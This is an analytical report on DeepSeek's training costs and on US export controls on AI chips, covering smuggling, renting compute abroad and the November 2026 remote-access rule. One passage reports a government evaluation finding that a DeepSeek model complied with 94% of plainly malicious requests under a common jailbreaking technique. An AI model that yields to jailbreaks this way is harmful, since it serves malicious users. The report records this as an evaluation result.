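The cost figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. The company added up the hours each chip ran and multiplied the total by $2, its assumed hourly rent for one H800. DeepSeek used the same method in a later version of the R1 paper.

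| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V3, main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1, preparing training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1, training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

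The 2.788 million chip-hours reported for V3 are plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called mixture of experts. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, so V3 needed roughly 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a thirtieth of BIS's 10²⁶ threshold. Over the reported hours, each chip would have averaged about 330 trillion operations a second, about a third of the H800's 16-bit peak. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas for training costs to V3 and got 2.5 million hours, close to the reported figure.

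According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Llama 3.1, a comparable model from the American company Meta, took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, 11 times as many as V3. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as V3, so this design choice probably accounts for most of the difference in hours.

DeepSeek spent much more than the dollar figure to develop V3. The technical report excludes earlier research and trial runs from the figure, and a rental price also leaves out staff and the purchase of the cluster. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Amodei estimated that 50,000 chips of the H100's generation cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 H800s alone would have cost about $41 million. The report also lists no cost for the early R1-series model used in V3's final tuning.

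Some press coverage, including Meyer's (2025) *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, then mistakenly gave the number as the cost of R1. In September 2025, DeepSeek published R1's own cost in the journal *Nature* as $294,000, which could be mistaken for the full cost of developing the model. That sum covers only the R1 rows of the table. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that it comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the underlying model.

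R1's extra training took little computing power because V3 already had much of the ability. DeepSeek gave the model questions whose answers a computer could check, had it write 16 answers to each, and adjusted its parameters to make the better-than-average answers more likely. After 198 hours of training on 512 chips, R1-Zero's score on the mathematics competition had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Which chips DeepSeek had

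Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until BIS tightened its rule in October 2023. Nvidia confirmed that DeepSeek's H800s had arrived before then, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. If so, V3 and R1 are evidence about the 2022 rule. They provide little evidence about how well the tighter rule worked, even though it had already replaced the 2022 rule when DeepSeek trained them.

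DeepSeek also had older A100s, which Chinese companies could buy freely until October 2022. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of an interview that Liang gave in July 2024, puts High-Flyer's stock of A100s at 10,000. DeepSeek used A100s for experiments on a smaller model to prepare for R1. The H20 was still legal to export when R1 came out.

The dispute is about H100s, which Nvidia could never lawfully sell to China. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of them after the controls began. According to CTV News, Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had guessed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H100s, H800s and H20s. TechNode (2025), citing The Information, reported that 30,000 of them were H20s.

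An H20 does arithmetic at only 15% of an H100's speed, so those 30,000 H20s would be equivalent to about 4,500 H100s for training, and the whole stock to about 24,500. Amodei thought 50,000 chips put DeepSeek within a factor of two or three of the major American AI companies. The gap in arithmetic capacity would be roughly twice as large.

In July 2026, minutes leaked of a meeting Liang had held with investors. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he told them that DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its competitors did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips". This account is second-hand, and Liang had a reason to exaggerate because the investors were worried about chips. It also doesn't show that DeepSeek used such chips for V3 or R1.

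### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Critics of the controls argued that a shortage of chips had forced Chinese engineers to work more efficiently, and that the United States had thereby helped create a rival that needed fewer American chips. Liang's interview gives the argument some support, since he said that DeepSeek studied new model designs to get more capability out of "limited resources".

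V3's developers also wrote software that moves data between chips while the chips are calculating, which avoids most of the waiting. The technical report describes a bottleneck between servers, whereas the H800's slower links mainly join chips inside a server. A team with H100s would therefore have had much the same problem.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) provide the best statistical evidence for the scarcity argument in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards compressing models and running them cheaply. They also counted how often developers copied public code for language models to work on it. Around major American policy announcements, the weekly number of copies rose by 0.143 per project in China and by 0.012 in the United States. These are associations, and ChatGPT, released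 only weeks after the first controls, changed what AI researchers worked on everywhere. The copying also measures interest in open models rather than skill at training them cheaply.

Other parts of Liang's interview count against the argument that scarcity breeds efficiency. One of DeepSeek's main inventions, a way of storing a model's working memory in 5 to 13% of the usual space, began with a young researcher who had reviewed earlier designs and wanted to try an alternative. Liang didn't mention chips when he told that story. He also estimated that China's best developers needed four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to weaker designs and training methods and the other to less efficient use of data. The controls were then 21 months old, and scarcity had not yet made Chinese developers in general efficient by that measure.

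### Amodei's reply

Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, argued that V3 was roughly what people should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality fell about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, so a company matching it in late 2024 should have paid a third or a quarter as much. V3 was also weaker than Sonnet, which he treated as another factor of two in cost. A model about eight times cheaper than Sonnet would therefore be "on trend". Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $40 million, an eighth of that would be $5 million, close to DeepSeek's figure.

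The calculation depends heavily on the guess of a fourfold yearly gain, and Amodei did not disclose Sonnet's exact cost. In 2020 his team had published a rate of 1.68-fold a year, which would give an expected saving of only about 3.4-fold and make V3 look like a real jump. But the older figure leaves out improvements in hardware and engineering, and Amodei thought progress had since sped up. He credited V3 with "genuine and impressive innovations". In his view, the difference this time was that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected fall in costs.

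His case for the controls doesn't depend on V3 being on trend. He argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend the same money or more on a better model instead of buying fewer chips, so each chip becomes more valuable and withholding it matters more. He wanted the controls to keep China from getting the millions of chips that he thought the most powerful systems would need in 2026 or 2027, and never expected them to stop a few tens of thousands. He wrote that a billion dollars' worth of chips can be hidden from customs officers, but that it would be hard to hide a hundred billion dollars' worth.

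The controls would also take time to work, because China could keep using the chips it already owned. Sam Bresnick of CSET told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15% and might need another year or two to have their full effect. The gap would grow as American companies installed newer chips. This account is reasonable, but defenders of the controls could also use it to excuse any early disappointment, so it needs a later result that could prove it wrong. If Amodei and Bresnick were right, DeepSeek should have struggled as training runs grew, whereas tighter controls should not have slowed it much if it had learned to do without large numbers of chips.

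### The year after R1

DeepSeek was working on R2, the successor to R1, when the Trump administration began requiring licences to export the H20 to China in April 2025. In June, The Information reported that a shortage of H20s had delayed R2 and was also making it harder for customers to run R1. The same report said that Liang was dissatisfied with R2's performance, though it is unclear whether more chips would have improved it.

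In August the *Financial Times* gave a different reason. Three sources told the newspaper that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek after R1's release to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Ascend chips but ran into persistent technical problems. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* reports that Huawei sent engineers, but the team still could not complete a successful run. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

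Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and they support Amodei's side to different degrees. A shortage of H20s is a direct effect of American policy, while a failed run on Huawei's chips is partly an effect of Chinese policy, since DeepSeek still had Nvidia chips to go back to. In either case, DeepSeek still needed good hardware despite its clever engineering. That August it released an update called V3.1 instead of R2, and it did not preview its next major model, V4, until April 2026.

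DeepSeek's own statements also suggest that the controls constrained it. In 2024 Liang said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". According to ChinaTalk's account of the 2026 minutes, he was still discussing China's hardware constraints with investors, though he expected those constraints to disappear in time. As a chip buyer, Liang had an interest in complaining about the ban, but he made the 2024 remark when hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of his company.

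In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, comparing R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less to use. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

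These results show that DeepSeek was behind, but they don't show that the controls were the cause. In January, Amodei had already put V3 seven to ten months behind American models. CAISI did not measure the gap in months, so comparing the two findings can't show whether it had widened. CAISI compared the cost of using the models, which doesn't contradict DeepSeek's claims about training. The Commerce Department, which published the evaluation, also runs the export controls, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates". The same release reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, a figure that matters more to anyone who, like David Sacks, measures the contest by adoption.

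### How Washington and Beijing responded

Sacks said R1 showed that Trump had been "right to rescind the Biden EO" on AI, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for its AI companies. The dates are a bigger problem for Sacks's argument. Trump revoked the order on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before the market fell. He had also announced Stargate, a privately funded $500 billion programme of data centres, before the market fell. Neither decision can have been a response to R1. Officials were using a Chinese success to support a policy they already held, which is weak evidence of reciprocity.

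Two later American steps are better candidates for a response to R1. The US began requiring a licence for H20 exports less than three months after R1's release, and Amodei had called for a ban on that chip in his essay. The timing fits a response but doesn't prove one. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration directed CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models, which led to the report on DeepSeek. That was plainly a reaction to Chinese progress, though a very small one by the standards of an arms race.

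High-Flyer paid for R1, and AGI was Liang's own goal, so the model was not a move by the Chinese government. Beijing did take an interest, however. Liang was a guest at a symposium on government policy in January 2025, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, and many Chinese businesses and government bodies connected R1 to their internal systems that year.

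Policies that Beijing changed because of R1 are harder to find. Jin and colleagues show that China's national plans already promoted open-source software and technological self-reliance before DeepSeek released either model. Transformer found no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state programme to build AGI would probably need. The clearest new step was the pressure on DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, which was a response to American export controls more than to American AI models. That pressure also appears to have delayed the work of China's best-known AI company by months. A government whose first priority was to reach AGI before the United States would more likely have let DeepSeek train on the best chips it could get.

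## Chinese access to chips outside China: the Diffusion Rule, smuggling and rented computing power

DeepSeek trains its models inside China, but by late 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their most advanced language models in Southeast Asian data centres, on Nvidia chips they could not legally buy for use in China. ServerNews' *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии*, a summary on a Russian technology site, reports that an operator in Singapore told the *Financial Times* this was the obvious choice, because the newest models need the best chips and the arrangement was legal. American rules controlled who could buy a chip and where it could go, but put few limits on who could use it once it was there.

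The Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have limited how many chips reached such data centres. The Trump administration dropped it two days before companies had to comply and took 18 months to replace it.

### The Diffusion Rule of January 2025

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the Diffusion Rule, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) noted that Biden's officials had reportedly consulted Trump's incoming team about it. Before the rule, a company in Singapore or Poland could buy advanced chips without a licence if it had no Chinese parent.

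The rule extended the licence requirement to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, among them Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, kept nearly free access. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. Most countries, including India, Malaysia, Singapore, Israel and Poland, fell in between, and BIS capped what each could receive.

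The basic cap was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP, which the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, needed no licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Data-centre companies could import more than the basic cap if BIS approved them in advance and they accepted security conditions and limits on where they put their computing power, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

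The rule also restricted exports of the weights, or learned parameters, of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted models whose weights were public. A thief could copy the file containing a model's weights, and a country that obtained it would not need the chips used to train the model. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) thought that keeping frontier models from adversaries might be "a rare area of common ground", but the Trump administration eventually removed this control along with the rest of the rule.

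Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said that the rule would keep the most advanced AI out of adversaries' hands while sharing its benefits with partners. Nvidia replied that the rule was "cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure" and would do nothing for American security, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Most of the capped countries were indeed not adversaries, and several were allies. The rule also divided the European Union, capping Poland but not Germany or France. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* records considerable pushback from American allies.

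Supporters of capping chip exports to friendly countries predicted that data centres there would end up serving Chinese customers. Nvidia objected, predicting that buyers who faced American bureaucracy would go elsewhere. Neither prediction was properly tested, because companies did not have to comply with the Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025.

On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime. The Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to the November 2026 rule that replaced it (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

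In May 2025, BIS warned chip sellers to be suspicious of data centres anywhere that trained AI models for companies based in China. But the warning concerned models that might help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so a Chinese company could still train a commercial chatbot abroad. For some friendly countries, the administration replaced the caps with individual deals. In July 2026, for example, BIS announced in *News and Updates* (2026) that the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies could receive advanced chips without a licence, and that the country had reaffirmed a commitment to make matching investments in American data centres.

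### Smuggling, buying abroad and renting

News reports often fail to distinguish three ways a Chinese company can gain access to restricted chips. The three differ in their legal status and in how a government could stop them.

| Channel | Where the chip runs | Law before 19 November 2026 | Law since |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smuggling | In China | Illegal | Illegal |
| Buying through a third country | Abroad | In most countries, legal without a licence for non-Chinese buyers; Chinese-owned buyers needed a licence | Most buyers in five more countries also need a licence |
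| Renting remotely | Abroad, on someone else's machines | Generally treated as legal | Data centres need a licence above a set amount of computing power |

Chinese-owned companies needed a US licence to buy advanced chips abroad, but not to rent them. In 2026 BIS confirmed that this requirement, which dates from 2023, still applied anywhere in the world, although it was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned all the applications without acting on them, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, which draws on records that a House committee released. A Malaysian company, however, could buy the same chips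 without a licence and rent them to ByteDance.

BIS had long accepted this result. It had published advice that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, because the seller doesn't ship anything to the user. But in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS wrote that exporters had already needed a licence if a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it urged violators to report themselves. Some rentals that the industry considered lawful may therefore have broken the rules.

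The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that leaving the rental gap open might serve a purpose, since cloud access lets the US government see what Chinese technology companies are doing, protects American companies' market share, and leaves the government a restriction it could impose later. The last point is the strongest, because a government can order a data centre to cut off a tenant but can't recall a chip that is already in Beijing. Even so, cutting off a tenant wouldn't take back a model it had already finished training.

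### The evidence on smuggling

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a Californian maker of AI servers, and two other people associated with the company. The prosecutors alleged a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, including servers containing Nvidia chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said for years that there was no evidence of such smuggling, and once remarked that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and won't fit in a backpack. According to Reuters, smugglers ship servers to an intermediary in a third country, which sends them on.

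In December 2025 an American export-control officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check that an intermediary company still had its Nvidia servers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Mint. According to the indictment, the officer saw dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones, and the company had already sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China. The case is still before the courts. At the time, the United States had eight export-control officers for the whole world and one for Southeast Asia.

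Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments and investigative reporting to count nearly 300,000 "H100-equivalents" (each the computing power of one H100 chip) smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected cases, Epoch put the total between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the computing power in China.

The range is very wide, but trade figures also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (2026). An earlier model by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone. Both estimates extrapolate from known cases, so they are less independent than they look.

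Dario Amodei has claimed that a billion dollars' worth of chips can be hidden, but that it would be hard to hide $10 billion or $100 billion worth. At $20,000 a chip, the figure he used for DeepSeek's stock, Epoch's median comes to about $13 billion, which is more than the $10 billion he thought would be hard to hide. The bottom of Epoch's range comes to about $6 billion, which is less.

### Megaspeed and the Nvidia affair

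Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to tell smuggling from lawful renting of computing power. It has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and it provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). A Singaporean company could lawfully do both, but the Commerce Department has been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed illegally forwarded chips to China.

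In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. The following month Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls.

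The case became front-page news when Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026 after acknowledging extramarital affairs. Press reports linked him to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him and whom American officials suspect of being a Chinese intelligence asset. NPR said it could not verify the claims independently, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Beijing called the spying accusations "groundless". Megaspeed says Alice Huang left the company in August 2025.

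On 17 November Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring Jensen Huang back. It reinstated him on 23 November, after President Trump supported his return and senior officials assured the directors that it posed no risk to national security. Nvidia also set up a board committee on export-control compliance.

The same day, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, the first additions since October 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained that the Commerce Department was taking too long, and had asked whether Nvidia was selling to "what were obviously pass-through shell companies", according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

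Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that BIS had left out a footnote it normally uses to extend such a listing to foreign-made goods. Since TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, he argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's supply. A BIS spokesman rejected this reading. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* agrees with BIS about advanced chips, because a separate rule already covers them wherever they are made. The listing's timing limits its effect more, since Nvidia says it had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier.

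### Data centres in Johor

While the Diffusion Rule went unenforced, companies invested more than $30 billion in data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries. They built much of the computing capacity for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Malaysia is on good terms with Beijing, has a large Chinese-speaking population and welcomes the data-centre industry. Most of the growth was in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore.

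According to ChinaTalk's analysis of Epoch AI's data, data centres in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three data centres in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch tracks at such sites. The ten-month increase was about 14 times the 50,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an ordinary middle-tier country over three years. Approved data-centre companies could have exceeded that cap, so the rule might not have prevented all of this growth, but it is hard to see how Johor could have grown so fast under it.

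Chinese companies were renting chips abroad before 2025, so the business predates the shelving of the Diffusion Rule. The October 2023 controls had not prohibited it. According to the *Financial Times*, training abroad increased steadily after April 2025, when Washington began requiring licences for the H20. Chinese developers thus lost the best chip they could legally buy at home a few weeks before the United States dropped its plan to limit the supply in neighbouring countries.

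Chinese companies kept some of their computing in China. They increasingly used Chinese chips for inference, and China's rules against exporting personal data kept some work, such as tuning models for Chinese customers, in the country. They used much of the computing power they rented abroad for training, which American officials most wanted to slow down.

### How much of China's computing power is rented?

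In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that China gets 24% of its AI computing power through remote access and another 22% through smuggling. The institute calculated these shares by adding up the Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity that Chinese companies could use, all converted into H100-equivalents. The total for 2026 was 4.6 million, of which about 1 million was remote, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which relays coverage in the *South China Morning Post*.

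Dividing the rounded figures gives 22%, close to the published 24%. Before the new rule, the institute projected that 2.8 million of 8.8 million, or 32%, would be rented in 2027.

ChinaTalk's model puts the rented share of China's computing power at about a fifth for November 2026, down from more than a third in its estimate that April. ChinaTalk changed its model between the two estimates, so the drop doesn't show that renting had declined. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the ChinaTalk article that set out the April estimate, put China's access at about an eighth of the world's total computing power. The two organisations differ mainly over how much computing power China has in total, since their estimates of the rented part are close, at 1 million and roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

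All of these figures are inferred, because rental contracts are private and researchers can't identify a building's tenants from its power supply. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, "not gospel". Both ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress favour tighter controls on renting, which is a reason to want estimates from other sources. The cancelled deals and rejected applications confirm that demand is large. In early November 2026, for example, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns.

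Rented chips matter more for training the most advanced models than their share of the total implies, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do. ChinaTalk estimates that they supply a third of the computing power China can use for such training. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. Nvidia has never been allowed to sell Blackwell chips to China, so the laboratories must have rented them or used smuggled ones, but DePue's evidence doesn't show which.

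### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its replacement for the Diffusion Rule on 16 November 2026, four days after Jensen Huang resigned, and the rule took effect on 19 November. BIS normally writes its own rules, but it announced that this one was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads the phrase as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. Critics had accused Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, of stalling.

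The Diffusion Rule began with the country where a chip was going. The new rule begins with the data centre's customers. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. In H100s, the threshold is:

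12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The threshold of 758 H100s is a small cluster, which would need more than four years at its theoretical peak to perform 10²⁶ operations. But DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s, and a data centre renting out a cluster that size would be at 2.7 times the threshold. The threshold is also less than half of what the Diffusion Rule allowed as a small order.

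A Malaysian data centre that wanted to rent 1,000 H100s to Alibaba would need a licence, because the chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 15.8 million. It couldn't avoid the requirement by putting 500 chips in each of two buildings that share the work, because BIS counts linked data centres together. It couldn't use a broker either, because indirect access also counts. If the data centre refused to identify its customers, the chip supplier would have to treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

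The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre operator bought chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that requires a licence. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. BIS guidance of 1 December gives the deadline as 17 February 2027.

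The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up in China. Buyers with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier reports each shipment monthly. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor there can't. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips going to the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too, unless the United States has already approved the buyer.

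Data centres don't need a licence for computing power that they provide only for a "commercial recommender system". BIS defines this as a system that exclusively ranks, filters or suggests products or content, such as the software that chooses the next video in an app. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. McGuire warned that a broad reading would make the exemption "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". The exemption could matter a great deal because DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. According to ChinaTalk, the customer is probably ByteDance, which recommends videos and also builds advanced AI models. The same chips can be used for either purpose, and an inspector can't tell which by looking at them.

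Chinese companies may also still be able to rent chips inside the United States. BIS regulates exports, and a sale to an American data centre is not an export. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this point, but the law is an obstacle as well as the rule's wording.

BIS's authority abroad is also in some doubt. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud services, but Congress had not passed it. WilmerHale infers that BIS seemed to think it needed a change in the law. BIS can answer that it is regulating the chips, which it has always had power over, and only attaching conditions to their use. That answer is more convincing for future shipments than for a Malaysian company that bought its chips lawfully in 2025 and now needs American permission to keep a customer.

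### What the rule has done so far

The day after the rule took effect, Damac, a Dubai company that provides Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia chips, responded by cancelling a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia and giving up its deposit. It had announced the purchase four days earlier. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose major customers include ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its clients by mid-2027, a shift it began before the rule. Some operators in the region had written contracts that let them cut off Chinese tenants if American rules changed.

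BIS has promised to review each licence application on its merits but has not yet announced how it will decide them. Operators in Southeast Asia expect licences for Chinese clients to be hard to get. The United States is also hiring inspectors. It plans to have 20 export-control officers abroad by the end of 2026, with new posts in Malaysia and Thailand. It could have 65 a year later if Congress provides the money. Congress is considering adding several export-control bills to its annual defence act.

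ChinaTalk modelled how long the rule would delay China's supply of computing power for frontier training. By the end of 2028, the delay would be a little more than a month for every 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops, so stopping half would set China back by between five and six months. The biggest unknown is how much the rule will stop, which depends on how many licences BIS grants and how many tenants hide behind intermediaries. ChinaTalk expects a shorter delay in what Chinese models can do, because Chinese laboratories can learn from existing American models.

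Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, appears to be among the most exposed. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and was already behind schedule. One source said the new restrictions could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

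These accounts are anonymous, and Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete cut-off, which the rule doesn't impose. American companies were also blocking Chinese developers from training on their models' outputs. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects this blocking to slow intermediate updates first, while the loss of rented chips would mainly hurt the large training runs behind flagship models. If a Chinese model is delayed in early 2027, it may be hard to tell which measure caused the delay.

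The rule could also increase smuggling. Some industry officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that small operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to disappear and ship their chips to China. A rented chip in Johor is at a known location and can be regulated through licence conditions, but the United States can do very little about a chip once it is in China.

### How far this was denial

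Until November 2026 the United States barred Chinese companies from owning its best chips but let them use those chips abroad, so a Chinese laboratory could rent Blackwell chips that no president had allowed it to buy. A government set on withholding computing power from a rival would hardly have left this gap open for so long, especially after BIS had asked for comments on it in 2023. The episode better fits the sellers' idea of the contest, since Nvidia sold its chips, Southeast Asian companies bought American equipment, and Chinese developers kept writing software for it.

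The new rule is much closer to denial. American companies lose business because of it, and Washington attached no fee and asked Beijing for nothing in return. Its stated purpose is to stop Chinese companies from getting around the existing chip ban. A US official told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was not meant to stifle legitimate business, which fits the exemption for recommender systems. The government wants to withhold the computing power needed to build advanced models, but is willing to let Chinese companies keep renting chips for online shopping and video recommendations.

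Even so, BIS did not adopt a presumption of denial for the rental licences, and it continued to license H200s for China itself. The timing also suggests that the rule was a response to politics in Washington more than to Beijing's actions. Supporters had been asking for a rental rule for about a year, and it came out the week after a scandal put the Commerce Department under pressure to act. The first decisions on Johor, due by mid-February, will be a harder test for the administration, because refusing a licence will mean taking paying customers away from data centres full of Nvidia's chips.

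## Nvidia's H20 and H200: sales allowed, blocked and declined

While Chinese companies rented Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia, Washington and Beijing were each deciding which Nvidia chips could enter China. The United States blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again that summer in return for a share of the revenue, and in December cleared the much stronger H200 for a larger share. Beijing then kept most Chinese companies from taking delivery. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, and Congress was preparing to remove some of these decisions from the president's control.

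### The H20, from ban to revenue share

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just below the American thresholds, so BIS needed another way to block its export. It sent Nvidia an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular product and requires no public rule. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reports that, according to Nvidia, the government said the requirement "addresses the risk" that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and would last "for the indefinite future". AMD's MI308 also needed a licence.

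The ban lasted about three months. In July Nvidia applied to resume sales and said American officials had promised to approve them promptly, Wccftech reported. At the time, the United States and China were trading concessions over rare-earth magnets. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the H20 had "played a significant role in the rise of PRC AI companies like DeepSeek".

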